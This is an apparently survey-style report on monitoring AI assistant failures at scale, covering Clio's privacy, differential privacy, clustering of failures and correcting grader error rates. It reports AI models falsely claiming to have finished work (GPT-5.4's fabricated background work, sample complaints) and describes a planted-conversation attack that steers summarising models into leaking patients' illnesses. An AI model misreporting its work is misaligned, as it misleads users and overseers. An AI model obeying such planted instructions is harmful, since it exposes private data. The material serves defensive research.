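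By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions and received only clusters and counts.

The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

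Anthropic has also started sampling some conversations every day, according to its June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026). Each earlier report used a single seven-day sample. Daily samples could help developers find short-lived faults. A seven-day sample from May would have missed Claude Code's four-day word limit, but daily counts might have shown a jump when the limit began.

### Can private facts leak?

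Clio's privacy depends largely on models following their instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when an attacker tries to make the models fail at this. They ran a local copy of Clio on WildChat conversations, adding invented medical ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the patient's illness. To do so, the attacker planted conversations that were likely to join the patient's cluster, with instructions meant to steer the models writing the summaries.

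With Claude models and a sample of 1,000 conversations, the best attack found the illness for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% for an attacker who guessed from the known facts alone. Larger samples gave much better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when confident, the attack extracted the illness from 26% of the medical conversations in a sample of 1,000 but only 2% in a sample of 100,000, although its few answers in the larger sample were always correct.

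The auditing stage failed to catch these leaks. Across Claude and three other model families, Annamalai and colleagues gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed an illness, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age, gender and symptoms were too general to identify anyone.

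Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers such attacks impractical. It argues that an outsider would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and then pass human review. The company also asked specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters of the 2026 pilot. The specialists identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations to expose someone. They add that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance.

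In the experiment, the patient's conversation was always in the sample. A real attacker can plant more conversations but cannot make Anthropic sample the victim's. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a thousand, even a perfect attack on a chosen conversation would fail 99.9% of the time. The risk to any particular person therefore seems low, but the experiment shows that several imperfect safeguards can all fail on the same conversation.

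### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits mathematically how much the results of an analysis can depend on any one record. Take two sets of conversations that are identical except that one includes Marta's and the other does not. An analysis *M*, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair *x* and *x′*, and every set *E* of possible results,

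Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Adding or removing Marta's conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and 2.7 when ε is 1. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation is in the data can become at most 73% sure after seeing the results. This holds whatever else they know, even if they planted many of the other conversations.

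*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Clio-like system with this guarantee, built at Google Research. The system clusters conversations using a form of k-means that adds random noise when placing the centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each sampled conversation, a model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes each cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords. Because this model receives no conversations or summaries, it cannot reveal more than the keywords do, even if it fails to follow instructions.

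The steps that add noise share a privacy budget, ε, which is the sum of the amounts used to place cluster centres, measure cluster sizes and count keywords. With a fixed ε, more accurate keyword counts leave less of the budget for accurate clusters.

The guarantee covers only the published descriptions, and the developer's models still have to read the conversations. It also protects each conversation rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone with many conversations. If Marta had ten conversations in the data and ε were 1, including them could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

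Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio, because Anthropic has not released Clio's code. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the comparison shows substantial losses in quality on several measures, including how many topics the descriptions cover, even when the privacy setting is weak. Yet *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that used Urania to analyse people's image requests, notes that evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones. Both findings can be true, because frequent, general keywords may produce clear descriptions of common topics while rarer topics disappear.

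For someone looking for failures, the missing topics are the bigger concern. If each conversation can contribute five keywords and the privacy budget for counting them is 1, the noise in each count is typically around 7. That much noise would hardly affect a keyword that 500 conversations share, but it could hide one that ten share. A failure that nobody has described is also unlikely to be on the keyword list. Urania can build the list from the conversations themselves, but it keeps only keywords that enough of them share. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer private method, says that earlier methods mostly look for categories one attribute at a time. Those methods could easily miss a failure that depends on a combination, such as wrong drug doses in one language.

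Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models and ε at 25, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, 65% were correct. The formal guarantee means little at these settings, since e^25 is about 72 billion. Urania still resisted the attack better than Clio because its noise sometimes put the wrong illness in a description.

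### What minimum cluster sizes hide

Clio drops small clusters because a description of fifty people's conversations, for example, usually reveals little about any one person. But dropping small clusters also hides rare failures. If a pattern has *prevalence* *p*, the share of conversations in which it occurs, a sample of *n* conversations will contain about *np* cases. If a cluster needs *k* conversations to appear, *n* has to be about *k/p* for the pattern to show up.

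Anthropic has not published Clio's minimum. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example, and report that OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use published only results that combined 100 users. Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially, mainly to stop descriptions from revealing which tools people use. The last column shows the effect of a minimum of 500.

| Prevalence of the failure | Sample needed if *k* = 50 | If *k* = 100 | If *k* = 500 |
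|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 million | 1 billion | 5 billion |

At these sample sizes, the expected number of cases only just reaches the minimum, so about half of all samples would fall short. A 95% chance of getting at least 50 cases requires an expected number of about 63.

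Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 made false claims of background work in 8.3 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations, as large as those in Anthropic's pilot, would contain about 21 cases. If a pattern had to appear in at least 50 conversations to be shown, this one would stay hidden until the sample reached about 600,000. With a minimum of 500, the sample would need to reach about 6 million.

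A large developer could afford this, since analysing 5 million conversations would cost about $2,400 at Clio's 2024 rate. The harder problem for a small company is that it may not have enough conversations. If it handles 10,000 turns a day and a typical conversation has five turns, it will need nearly seven years to collect 5 million conversations.

Even *k/p* is optimistic, because it assumes that all the cases end up in one cluster. Claude could fail to scale one item in a recipe, an invoice or a chemistry exercise, and Clio would put these in different clusters if it grouped conversations by request. If no cluster received more than a tenth of the cases, the sample would have to be ten times larger.

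A failure can also go unnoticed in a large cluster. If it occurs in 2% of the cluster's conversations, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 summaries the model reads comes from an affected conversation. Even if one does, the cluster's name may not mention the failure, because the prompt asks for a name that reflects most of the summaries. Grouping conversations by type of failure would avoid much of this dilution, but the group would still need *k* cases.

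Anthropic now merges some clusters that fall below the minimum rather than discarding them all. A rare failure may therefore remain as part of a mixed group whose description is too broad to identify it.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it applies neither the minimum cluster sizes nor the privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A handful of similar conversations could then show up as a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns across many conversations.

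### When staff may read conversations

An engineer could not learn from a cluster called "Correct errors in scaled recipes" which ingredient Claude forgot, or why. Someone usually has to read example conversations, and Anthropic's policy on access to them depends on the purpose. In research and product analysis with Clio, employees have no access to raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. When a safety run finds a suspicious cluster, a few designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged for breaking its rules.

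Clustering conversations led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed coordinated abuse. Staff had to investigate the accounts before banning them, and Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not act against accounts automatically based on clusters alone. This precaution is sensible because about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster do not clearly belong there.

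A small number of employees may also read conversations for limited purposes, such as auditing safety systems. Raters had to read 200 real conversations to validate Clio, because they could not judge whether a summary was accurate without seeing the original.

These rules suit misuse better than model failures. Marta did nothing wrong, so a classifier that looks for abuse is unlikely to flag her conversation, even though it contains the mistake an engineer would want to see. The engineer could look for the same mistake in conversations that users have agreed to let the company use to improve its models. Anthropic drew METR's Claude Code sample from such users. The engineer could also write new requests that match the cluster's description and see whether Claude fails again, though these may lack the detail that triggered the original error.

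If neither works, whether to read the original conversations depends on how much harm the failure could do. Baking powder missing from a recipe would hardly justify it, but a pattern of wrong drug doses might, provided that only a few authorised people read the conversations and that they stop once they understand the fault.

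## Grouping failures into patterns

Grouping conversations by topic, as Clio usually does, can scatter one failure over many clusters. Six made-up complaints show what changes when a developer groups them by failure instead:

| | Complaint | Topic | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It said it had added up all my receipts, but it skipped half of them." | Tax | Claimed to have finished when it had not |
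| 2 | "I told it I was self-employed and it used the rules for employees." | Tax | Ignored something the user had said |
| 3 | "It said it had checked every train that day. It had looked at two." | Travel | Claimed to have finished when it had not |
| 4 | "I said no overnight flights, so of course it picked one." | Travel | Ignored something the user had said |
| 5 | "It told me the whole recipe was in grams now. Half of it is still in ounces." | Cooking | Claimed to have finished when it had not |
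| 6 | "I said my son is allergic to nuts and it put almonds in the sauce." | Cooking | Ignored something the user had said |

Embedding the complaints as written would probably place 1 near 2, 3 near 4 and 5 near 6, because each pair shares a subject. Every cluster would contain one case of each failure, and a model naming the clusters would produce something like "Problems with tax help". But if a model first described what went wrong, without mentioning receipts, trains or recipes, complaints 1, 3 and 5 would get nearly identical descriptions, and so would 2, 4 and 6. The engineer would then have two clusters of three, each suggesting something to investigate.

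Grouping by failure loses information too. Almonds for an allergic child are much more dangerous than an overnight flight, so a developer has to record severity separately. Failures with similar descriptions can also have different causes. The assistant may have lacked information about the tax rules for self-employed people, but it probably could recognize an overnight flight and had lost track of the request.

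### Describing the failure first

*PARLEY* (2026) studied AI agents that solve puzzles in pairs. It used GPT-4o to list the errors in 400 conversations and describe each one in general language, such as "The agents repeated a failed approach without variation", without mentioning the puzzle grid. The researchers then embedded and clustered the 1,621 descriptions.

Clusters can still reflect the topic of a task rather than the kind of failure. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations between agents that each saw half of a puzzle. They chose 16 clusters because that was the smallest number at which a single family of puzzles dominated each one. The clusters had names like "failed to confirm wall layout", and the researchers had to regroup them by hand into four more general failures, such as accepting an answer without rechecking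 it. Their prompt avoided suggesting any kind of failure, but that does not keep words like "wall" out of the descriptions. Their embeddings were also based on which words a text contains, so two descriptions of the same mistake in different words could end up far apart.

Failure descriptions also resemble one another because they all describe failures. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduce this resemblance by subtracting the average embedding from each description's embedding. They tested this on 12 failures that they had sorted by hand into three kinds. The difference between the average similarity of failures of the same kind and that of failures of different kinds grew from 0.048 to 0.162.

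All these methods depend on the model's diagnosis. If the model writes "ignored the user's instructions" whenever it is unsure, the largest cluster may reflect the model's default wording more than the assistant's behaviour.

### Fixed categories or open discovery

A developer can instead write a list of categories and have a grader assign each failure to one. This makes it easy to compare one month with the next, but a new kind of failure will be put in the closest existing category.

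Broad categories can also combine failures that need different repairs. Huang, Ma and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories, and 264 went into "incomplete". Their own method divided these 264 among 163 groups. Some agents planned an action and never took it, while others kept researching until the run ended without creating the file. But the groups average fewer than two failures each, so much of the extra detail comes from putting single failures in their own groups.

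A model can also build the list of categories from the data. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) prompts the model for mutually exclusive categories and rules out vague ones such as "Other". This makes the list more informative, but the prompt also lets the model ignore ambiguous cases. Those cases are worth keeping when looking for new failures, because a growing number of them may be the earliest sign of a new pattern.

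For a product in continuous use, developers can start with open discovery and then update the list of patterns as new failures arrive. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) extracts customers' concerns from support chats, clusters them, and assigns later concerns to the existing clusters, with separate steps for splitting and merging clusters. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) prompts a model to compare each new failure with every existing cluster description. The model assigns the failure to a cluster that covers its mechanism, renames the cluster if its description would mislead, or creates a new cluster. With this method, the order in which failures arrive can affect the grouping, because a cluster given a broad name early may absorb failures that should have been grouped separately.

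### k-means or HDBSCAN

Clio's algorithm, k-means, puts every case in a group. If a seventh person complained that the assistant called them by the wrong name, k-means with two clusters would still put the complaint in one of them. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters in advance, usually without knowing how many kinds of failure there are.

HDBSCAN finds groups of densely packed embeddings. It measures how far each embedding is from its neighbours, links the ones that are close together, and keeps groups that have enough members and persist as the allowed distance shrinks. It labels everything else as noise. The analyst chooses a minimum group size instead of a number of groups.

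HDBSCAN can leave a large share of the data outside any cluster, as noise. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *ProbeLLM* to group wrong answers from language models, and it labeled between 32% and 51% of the cases as noise for the five models whose figures they report. These cases are still failures, and some may be early examples of a rare pattern, so it makes sense to cluster them again when more data arrives. k-means is better suited to mapping all the traffic, and HDBSCAN to finding a few tight groups worth an engineer's time.

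### Coarse or fine groups

ProbeAgent groups failures by linking pairs whose descriptions are very similar or, in doubtful cases, pairs that a model classifies as having the same mechanism. These links can form chains in which A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. Huang, Ma and colleagues therefore require the average similarity within a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any outside failure by a set margin.

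Without this rule, the 961 failures formed 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. With a margin of 0.05, they formed 505 groups, of which 381 contained a single failure. With a margin of 0.20, they formed 665 groups, of which 627 contained a single failure. A group with one member is a single incident, and nobody knows yet whether it belongs to a failure pattern.

How broad a group should be depends partly on the repair. "Claimed to have finished when it had not" may be specific enough for someone changing the training data, but too broad for an engineer who maintains the tool that reads receipts. Hierarchical clustering can serve both. *PARLEY* uses Ward's method, which starts with every description in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least spread when combined. An analyst can stop at any level and return to a finer one later.

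### Why successes are needed

An analyst who sees only failures cannot tell what is unusual about them. Take 10,000 conversations, 150 of which contain a failure:

| Conversations | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% |
| In other languages | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| About spreadsheets | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| About anything else | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |

A group of failures is informative only if failure is more common inside the group than outside it, and the analyst needs the successful conversations to calculate both rates. Four-fifths of the failures are in English, but only because four-fifths of all the conversations are. Fewer failures involve spreadsheets, but failure is six times as common in spreadsheet conversations as in the rest.

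This test does not work on a group defined by the failure itself. Every conversation in the group "claimed to have finished when it had not" is a failure, so the group's failure rate is 100% whatever the cause. The analyst has to find a circumstance that can also occur in successful conversations, such as a task with more than ten parts, and compare failure rates between conversations with and without it.

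*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that finds patterns in records of agents' work. Some of the system's own agents read a sample of the records and propose patterns. Others test each proposal on every record, comparing successful runs with failed ones, and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed patterns go into the system's report. Testing the proposals separately is useful because a model that has read thirty failures can nearly always find something they have in common.

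In a more demanding test, *TRUE* (2026) inserts a suspected source of failure into problems that a model had solved, removes it from problems the model had got wrong, and measures how the results change.

### ProbeLLM

ProbeLLM starts with questions from five standard tests and has a model write more, either on new topics or as variations on earlier questions. It checks the answers against known correct ones and tends to return to areas where failures have been common. For every wrong answer, GPT-5.2 describes how it differs from the correct one. ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. It also uses successes to describe each cluster more precisely.

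It then selects a few failures from the centre and edge of each cluster. For each failure at the edge, it finds the most similar question that the model answered correctly. Another model uses all of these examples to write the cluster's description. If an assistant got date calculations wrong only when they crossed 29 February, a model shown only the failures might describe the cluster as "date arithmetic". Successes with other dates would show that this was too broad.

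Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran 500 searches on each of 12 models. For four of these models, failures from the existing tests formed 2 to 6 clusters per model, while those from ProbeLLM formed 10 to 19. Five human annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The annotators also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, though these ratings don't isolate how much the successes contributed.

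An annotator may also recognise an intruder by its topic. The researchers tried to match the intruders for difficulty, but the embeddings include the questions, and some clusters look like topics. One GPT-5.2 cluster is about hyperfine splitting in EPR spectroscopy, a specialised laboratory technique, which identifies a topic the model fails on but not the mistake it makes.

The failures come from automated search, not user logs. A cluster may be large because the program kept returning to it, so its size doesn't indicate how often users encounter the problem. The method also needs questions with known answers, but many questions people ask an assistant have no single correct answer.

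### Can automatic methods recover known patterns?

Methods for finding unknown failure patterns are hard to judge because nobody has a list of the patterns they should find. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) made such lists from already labelled questions. They used the mathematics and health parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled with the skills they require.

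They calculated each label's *coverage*, the share of the model's errors that fall under it, and its *error ratio*, the number of wrong answers under it divided by the number of right ones. They counted a label as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least a third of the answers under it were wrong. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which covered 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which covered 37.6%.

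The researchers then hid the labels and used four methods to describe the patterns. Another model, o3-mini, compared the descriptions with each known pattern and scored the best match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). They ran seven tests, five on MathCAMPS with different models and two on MMLU.

| Method | How it works | Range of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o reads all the wrong answers and describes what they share | 2.9–4.5 | 3.6 |
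| Mapper graphs | Builds overlapping clusters and merges those with many errors | 1.7–4.5 | 3.2 |
| D5 | GPT-4o describes how the wrong answers differ from the right ones | 2.4–3.4 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters embeddings and refines each description with counterexamples | 2.4–3.1 | 2.9 |

(Mapper graphs produced no result for GPT-4o, so its average covers six tests.)

A description that scored 4 was generally detailed enough to use, while one that scored 3 often left out something essential. Most of the methods usually scored below 4. Giving them the model's written reasoning as well did not reliably help, and sometimes made the descriptions vaguer, with remarks about how complex a problem was instead of the skill it needed. The automatic scores were close to a human judge's for the direct method, the one the researchers checked.

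This result counts against the advice to include successes, because D5 was given right answers and did worse than the direct method, which was not. But the test may have favoured the direct method. The known patterns were school skills and academic subjects, so a model could score well by listing the topics of the wrong answers. The scores also measured only whether a method found the known patterns, with no penalty for adding false ones, which including successes should help to prevent. The highest scores came from MMLU mathematics, where every subject exceeded the error threshold, so any correctly named subject counted as a hit.

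The direct method may also be hard to use on real traffic. A model can read a few hundred wrong answers at once, but a large service would have to sample or group its failures first. GPT-4o was the strongest model whose errors the researchers studied. Its errors had only one pattern to find, and the direct method scored just 3.0 on them. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions, and newer models may well do better.

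### Failures in agent transcripts

An agent that edits files or searches databases can go wrong at any of dozens of steps, so its failures are harder to describe than a wrong answer. Huang, Ma and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. For each failure, GPT-5.6 identified the mistaken or missing action, when it happened, what triggered it and what the agent should have done. The researchers grouped the failures using a margin of 0.02 and got 565 groups, 361 of which contained only one failure.

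A description had to fit every failure in its group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. The system found such descriptions for 536 groups. One description, supported by five failures from three models, covers agents that reach the point where they should issue a command but keep planning it instead, and end the run without creating anything.

Two annotators then judged whether descriptions fit 30 failures that the researchers had withheld while forming the groups. They saw each failure with its assigned description and, separately, with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One annotator accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right, because a vague one would fit both groups.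 With only 30 cases, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

A failure can be described accurately and never happen again. To test for recurrence, the researchers wrote new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, data or file format, and ran the same agent on them. They tested 94 plausible explanations on at least three new tasks each. The failure recurred in at least two-thirds of the tasks for only 20 explanations, in a smaller share for 26, and in none for 48. Some of those 48 may describe real but rare failures, since three tasks are not many.

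### Checking a proposed pattern

The analyst should set some failures aside before clustering, then check whether the finished descriptions fit them. Huang, Ma and colleagues withheld a quarter of their failures. When a model matched a withheld failure to a description, a second comparison with a member of that group agreed 88.5% of the time. This figure leaves out failures that matched no description, and the same model made both judgements, so it reflects the model's consistency more than its accuracy. With real conversations, the analyst should also keep each user's conversations on one side of the split. Otherwise, one person's repeated requests could make a pattern seem to hold for new cases.

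A grading model's mistakes can form convincing clusters, because the same feature causes the same error each time. Grading the records again with a second model, preferably from another company, can show whether a pattern depends on the first model's biases. Manglik and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each rank reports from several analysis systems. The two models' rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 on two sets of tasks, but only 0.77 on the third, which had the longest and most complicated records.

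Many clustering programs start from random positions, and models can describe the same failure differently each time. The analyst can therefore repeat the whole process with another random seed and count how many pairs of failures still share a cluster. Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test by varying HDBSCAN's settings. Pairs that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55 to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but at 55% many groupings depend on the choice of settings. A cluster can also be stable because its members share a topic, such as tax, rather than a type of failure.

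As a last step, someone should read the cases, but one expert's approval is weak evidence because experts can disagree. Manglik and colleagues asked 12 experts to rate 23 findings from 1 to 5 on correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness. The experts' agreement was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sun and colleagues got agreement of 0.40 to 0.69 from four experts by asking yes-or-no questions about specific behaviours and supplying worked examples.

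For the complaints about unfinished work, two readers could each get the same twenty cases from the group, twenty similar failures from outside it and twenty successes, shuffled and without labels. They would judge whether the assistant in each case said it had finished something it had not. If they disagree on many cases, the description needs rewriting before anyone uses it to count failures.

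## Estimating how often a pattern occurs

A developer with a tested description of a pattern can give the description to a grader and count how many turns the grader flags in a large sample. The developer then has to correct that count for the grader's mistakes to estimate how common the pattern is.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose that a pattern occurs in 35 of every 100,000 turns, and a grader with 90% recall checks a million turns. It flags 315 of the 350 real cases. Even if its *false-positive rate*, the share of faultless turns that it wrongly flags, is only 0.1%, it also produces about 1,000 false flags, because almost all of the million turns are faultless. Only 24% of the flags are then real failures. A developer who divided flags by turns would report a rate of about 131 per 100,000, nearly four times too high.

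Some algebra removes the error, provided the developer knows how often the grader goes wrong. Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The grader flags a share *r* of the failures and a share *f* of everything else, so the flagged share of all turns is

*p* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing, meaning *r* is greater than *f*. In the example, the flagged share is 0.13147%, so the formula gives (0.13147% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 35 per 100,000.

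In practice the developer has to estimate the false-positive rate, and small errors in it have large effects:

| False-positive rate the developer assumes | Corrected estimate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 0.07% | 68 |
| 0.09% | 46 |
| 0.10% (the true value) | 35 |
| 0.11% | 24 |
| 0.13% | 1.6 |
| 0.14% | −9.5 |

A developer who gets a negative estimate at least knows that something is wrong. An estimate of 1.6 looks plausible, so the developer might decide that the pattern is too rare to bother with. Yet overestimating the false-positive rate by only 3 turns in 10,000 is enough to produce it. Errors in recall change the estimate much less. If the developer believed that recall was 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 35 to 39.

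To measure the false-positive rate directly, people have to label faultless turns by hand and count how many the grader flags. They would need about 380,000 faultless turns to establish a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, and the corrected estimate could still be off by 11 per 100,000 in either direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes splitting the labelling between failures and faultless cases in the proportion that makes the final estimate most precise. For a pattern this rare, nearly all the labelling should go to faultless turns.

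Real calibration sets can be very small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 could come from a false-positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, so they recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates. The method works well enough for something common. For a failure that occurs 35 times in 100,000 turns, even a perfect score on 94 examples without the failure would be nearly useless, because the false-positive rate could still be 3%, about 90 times the prevalence.

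Each recalculation also resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from one paper tend to resemble each other. A developer should resample whole users for the same reason. Otherwise, a few people who trigger the same failure hundreds of times will make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

Checking a sample of the flagged turns also corrects for false positives, and it takes less work than reading 380,000 faultless turns. If people check a random 400 of the 1,315 flagged turns and find that 24% are real failures, the developer can multiply the share of turns flagged by 24% and divide by the recall. This again gives 35 failures per 100,000 turns, with a margin of error of about 6 either way.

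Developers also need to know the grader's recall, which is hard to measure in real traffic. The grader in the example missed 35 failures among nearly a million unflagged turns, so a person would have to read about 28,500 of those turns to find one. Developers can instead test the grader on known failures, but these may be easier to recognise than failures nobody noticed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small. If a grader flags 30% of failures and 20% of faultless turns, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the result. The paper also considers PPI++, an estimator that takes the share of failures in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the grader's flag rates in the full and labelled samples.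 PPI++ does not require a separate estimate of the false-positive rate, but 2,000 randomly chosen turns would contain only 0.7 cases of the pattern on average, too few for a useful starting estimate.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose people or a flawless grader check 700,000 turns and find no cases. If the true prevalence is θ, the chance of this is (1 − θ)⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when θ is about 3 / 700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000. Any higher prevalence would produce a sample with no cases less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below 0.43 per 100,000. A service with a billion turns a day could still have up to about 4,300 cases a day.

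Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count before they compare rates, so that a zero count isn't treated as a zero rate. They estimate the rate as (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1) for *K* cases in *N* turns, which gives 0.07 per 100,000 for a sample of 700,000 turns with no cases. This is lower than the 95% limit because it is a single best guess.

The limit rises if the grader misses cases. It is 0.48 per 100,000 if the grader recognises 90% of cases, and 2.1 per 100,000 if it recognises only 20%. These figures assume the grader is equally likely to recognise every case, and that assumption can be badly wrong.

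*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions in production. The judge's recall was about 0.2, counted by pattern rather than by turn. In part of the study it flagged nothing, so the formula for correcting its flag rate could not recover the true prevalence. The researchers conclude that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is uninformative. They also calculate that if a judge this weak reported defects in 10% of cases, the true share might be 29 to 56%, but they call this only an order-of-magnitude illustration because the formula needs recall per turn.

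When a judge flags nothing, how much that tells us depends on which failures it misses. A judge that catches one in five cases of every pattern will eventually flag something if the sample is large enough, but one that catches every case of one pattern and none of four others will never flag those four, however many turns it reads. A pattern-level recall of 0.2 is closer to the second situation, so *Catching One in Five* is right to caution against trusting a judge that flags nothing.

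### OpenAI's threshold for unknown patterns

An audit has to discover a new pattern before a grader can count it. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new pattern would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations to find it, assuming the audit would find any pattern that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

As with Clio's minimum cluster sizes, the expected number of cases has to be well above the minimum, because a pattern expected to appear exactly ten times would fall short in about 46% of samples. Williams and colleagues allowed for up to ten new patterns and a total error of 5%. The chance that at least one of ten patterns falls short can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so they allowed each pattern 0.5%. The threshold θ* is then the prevalence at which

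Pr[fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 turns] = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005.

The number of cases follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of fewer than ten drops to 0.5% when the expected number is almost exactly 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000. At this threshold, a service with a billion turns a day would have about 28,600 cases of a new pattern each day.

Allowing for ten patterns has little effect on the threshold. It would be 2.24 per 100,000 if we allowed for only one pattern and about 3.4 if we allowed for a hundred. Because the audit found no new patterns, the allowance is stricter than necessary. A clean audit is misleading only if it missed every new pattern above the threshold, which is most likely when there is just one.

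The assumption that the audit finds every pattern with ten cases matters much more. If the audit found only 95% of these patterns, it would miss a single pattern at the threshold 5.5% of the time, which is more than the permitted error. If it found 80%, it would miss the pattern about 20% of the time, and if it found 20%, about 80% of the time. Collecting more conversations would not help with patterns that the audit cannot recognise.

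There is little evidence for the assumption. Williams and colleagues knew of only one new pattern from the GPT-5 series, the use of the browser as a calculator, and their audit of simulated conversations found it in a retrospective test. They describe this as "limited positive evidence about sensitivity", because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. Success in a single test would not be surprising even if the audit found only a tenth of all patterns.

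Other systems have done poorly on similar tasks. The judge in *Catching One in Five* missed most patterns, and the methods Stringham and colleagues tested often gave incomplete descriptions of patterns in a few thousand exam questions. OpenAI's audit may well be better than either, since it uses different models and methods, but assuming perfect recall is optimistic given these results.

Ten cases might also be too few for practical reasons. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would be mixed with about 700 false flags, and the audit might split them among several narrower patterns.

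A developer could test the assumption by planting failures. Engineers would invent a new kind of misbehaviour, edit ten responses in a large sample to show it, and run the audit on the sample without specifying what to look for. If they planted 59 different patterns and the audit found them all, they could say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such patterns. But the planted failures would have to be as subtle as real ones, and engineers tend to invent failures they would recognise themselves.

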